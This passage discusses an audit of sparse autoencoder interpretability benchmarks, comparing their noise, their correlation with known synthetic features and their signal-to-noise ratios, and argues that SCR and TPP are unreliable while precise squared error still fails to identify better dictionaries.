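Chanin first ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Since $s$ comes from only five runs, a difference must exceed about $3.93\,s$ to be significant at the 5% level. For one-atom probing, this threshold is 0.035, about half the gap between the scores of an SAE atom and a raw neuron. For TPP with ten atoms removed, the threshold is larger than the score itself.

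The second test used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs and correlated their benchmark scores with how closely their atoms matched the true directions. Sparse probing scores correlated reasonably well with this match, but they couldn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones. Probes using 16 atoms recognised single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every SAE, although the average match between atoms and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

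TPP scores with ten atoms removed did not correlate with how well the dictionaries matched the true features. SCR's correlation with that match was 0.65 with ten atoms removed but −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary, which contained the true features and their exact coefficients, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test can't cover them.

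For the third test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with L0 values of 50 and 100, and scored them repeatedly over 1.5 billion tokens. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the four SAEs' average scores divided by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. At a ratio of 1, a comparison at a single checkpoint is close to random.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with match to true features | Signal-to-noise ratio |
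|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | – | – | 14.2 |
| Sparse probing, one atom | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 4.2 |
| SCR, 10 atoms removed | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | – | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | – | 1.8 |
| TPP, 10 atoms removed | 0.039 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |

Squared error and explained variance tied at 14.2, and no other kind of measure came close. The nearest were two measures of how much reconstructions harm the model's predictions, at 10.4 and 8.4.

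With 50 or more atoms removed, TPP also fell during training for all four SAEs. With ten removed, TPP rose, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin takes these drops as a clear sign that the measures are faulty, since they would otherwise imply that training makes an SAE worse.

The argument assumes that training makes SAEs better, which is partly what the benchmarks are supposed to establish. Training lowers the error under a limit on sparsity, and the tests on artificial data show that this can favour wrong atoms. *SAEBench* also found that absorption increases with training, so concepts may really become harder to separate. The tests against known features are stronger evidence against SCR and TPP because they don't assume that training improves SAEs. Chanin's advice to stop using both measures therefore seems sound, at least until someone repairs them.

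### Why a precise measure can still be wrong

Squared error has little noise because it averages over every entry of a very large number of activations and requires no labels, extra classifiers or language-model judges. SAE training also minimises it directly. These properties do not make it a good measure of whether atoms match features. In the earlier example with two features and one active atom, the tilted atoms had the lower error, so repeating the measurement would favour the wrong atoms every time.

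In another part of the audit, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. The versions differed only in how many nested parts of the dictionary had to reconstruct each activation. Squared error ranked them in the same order all three times, with one nested part best and four worst. This order was predictable from the training loss, because each additional part adds a term to the loss and so reduces the relative weight of the complete reconstruction. The consistent ranking is therefore no evidence that the SAE with the lowest error had better atoms.

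Chanin doesn't report how squared error correlates with the true features in the 35 artificial SAEs. On the same artificial model, the design with the lowest error matched the true features best in Korznikov and colleagues' tests but not in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. So the dictionary with the lower error is sometimes the better one, but measuring the error precisely doesn't show when.

The audit also weakens the case against the criteria, because much of that case comes from benchmarks that disagree with reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs led on five measures, including SCR and TPP. Their lead on SCR is probably too large to be evaluation noise, since a 30% lead with 20 atoms removed would be about 0.08 and the threshold is 0.03. But SCR ranks a perfect dictionary below trained ones, so even a reliable lead on it is weak evidence of better features. The third measure, one-atom probing, produced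 scores in a narrow range. The other two are RAVEL and absorption. RAVEL is precise, but nobody can check it against known features. Chanin didn't audit absorption because it is meant to detect one specific fault, and the absorption test covers only spelling.

Noise can also make two measures seem unrelated when they are not. If only shares $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the variance in two scores reflect real differences between SAEs, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

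$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{s_1 s_2}.$$

Among the Matryoshka versions, differences between versions accounted for about 16% of the variance in automated interpretability and 5% in one-atom probing. The rest came from retraining and from changes between checkpoints. Even if a quantity measured without error tracked the differences between versions perfectly, its correlation would therefore be only about 0.4 with the interpretability scores and 0.2 with the probing scores. Across the whole set of benchmarks, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka versions. The low correlation for the Matryoshka versions could mean that the measures capture different qualities, or that they are too noisy for a relationship to show.

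A better benchmark seems possible. One variant of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully. These changes cut the smallest reliable difference for one atom from 0.035 to 0.004 and raise the signal-to-noise ratio to between 5.4 and 6.6. But the variant still separated the Matryoshka versions only weakly, and researchers usually have to choose between SAEs that are this similar.
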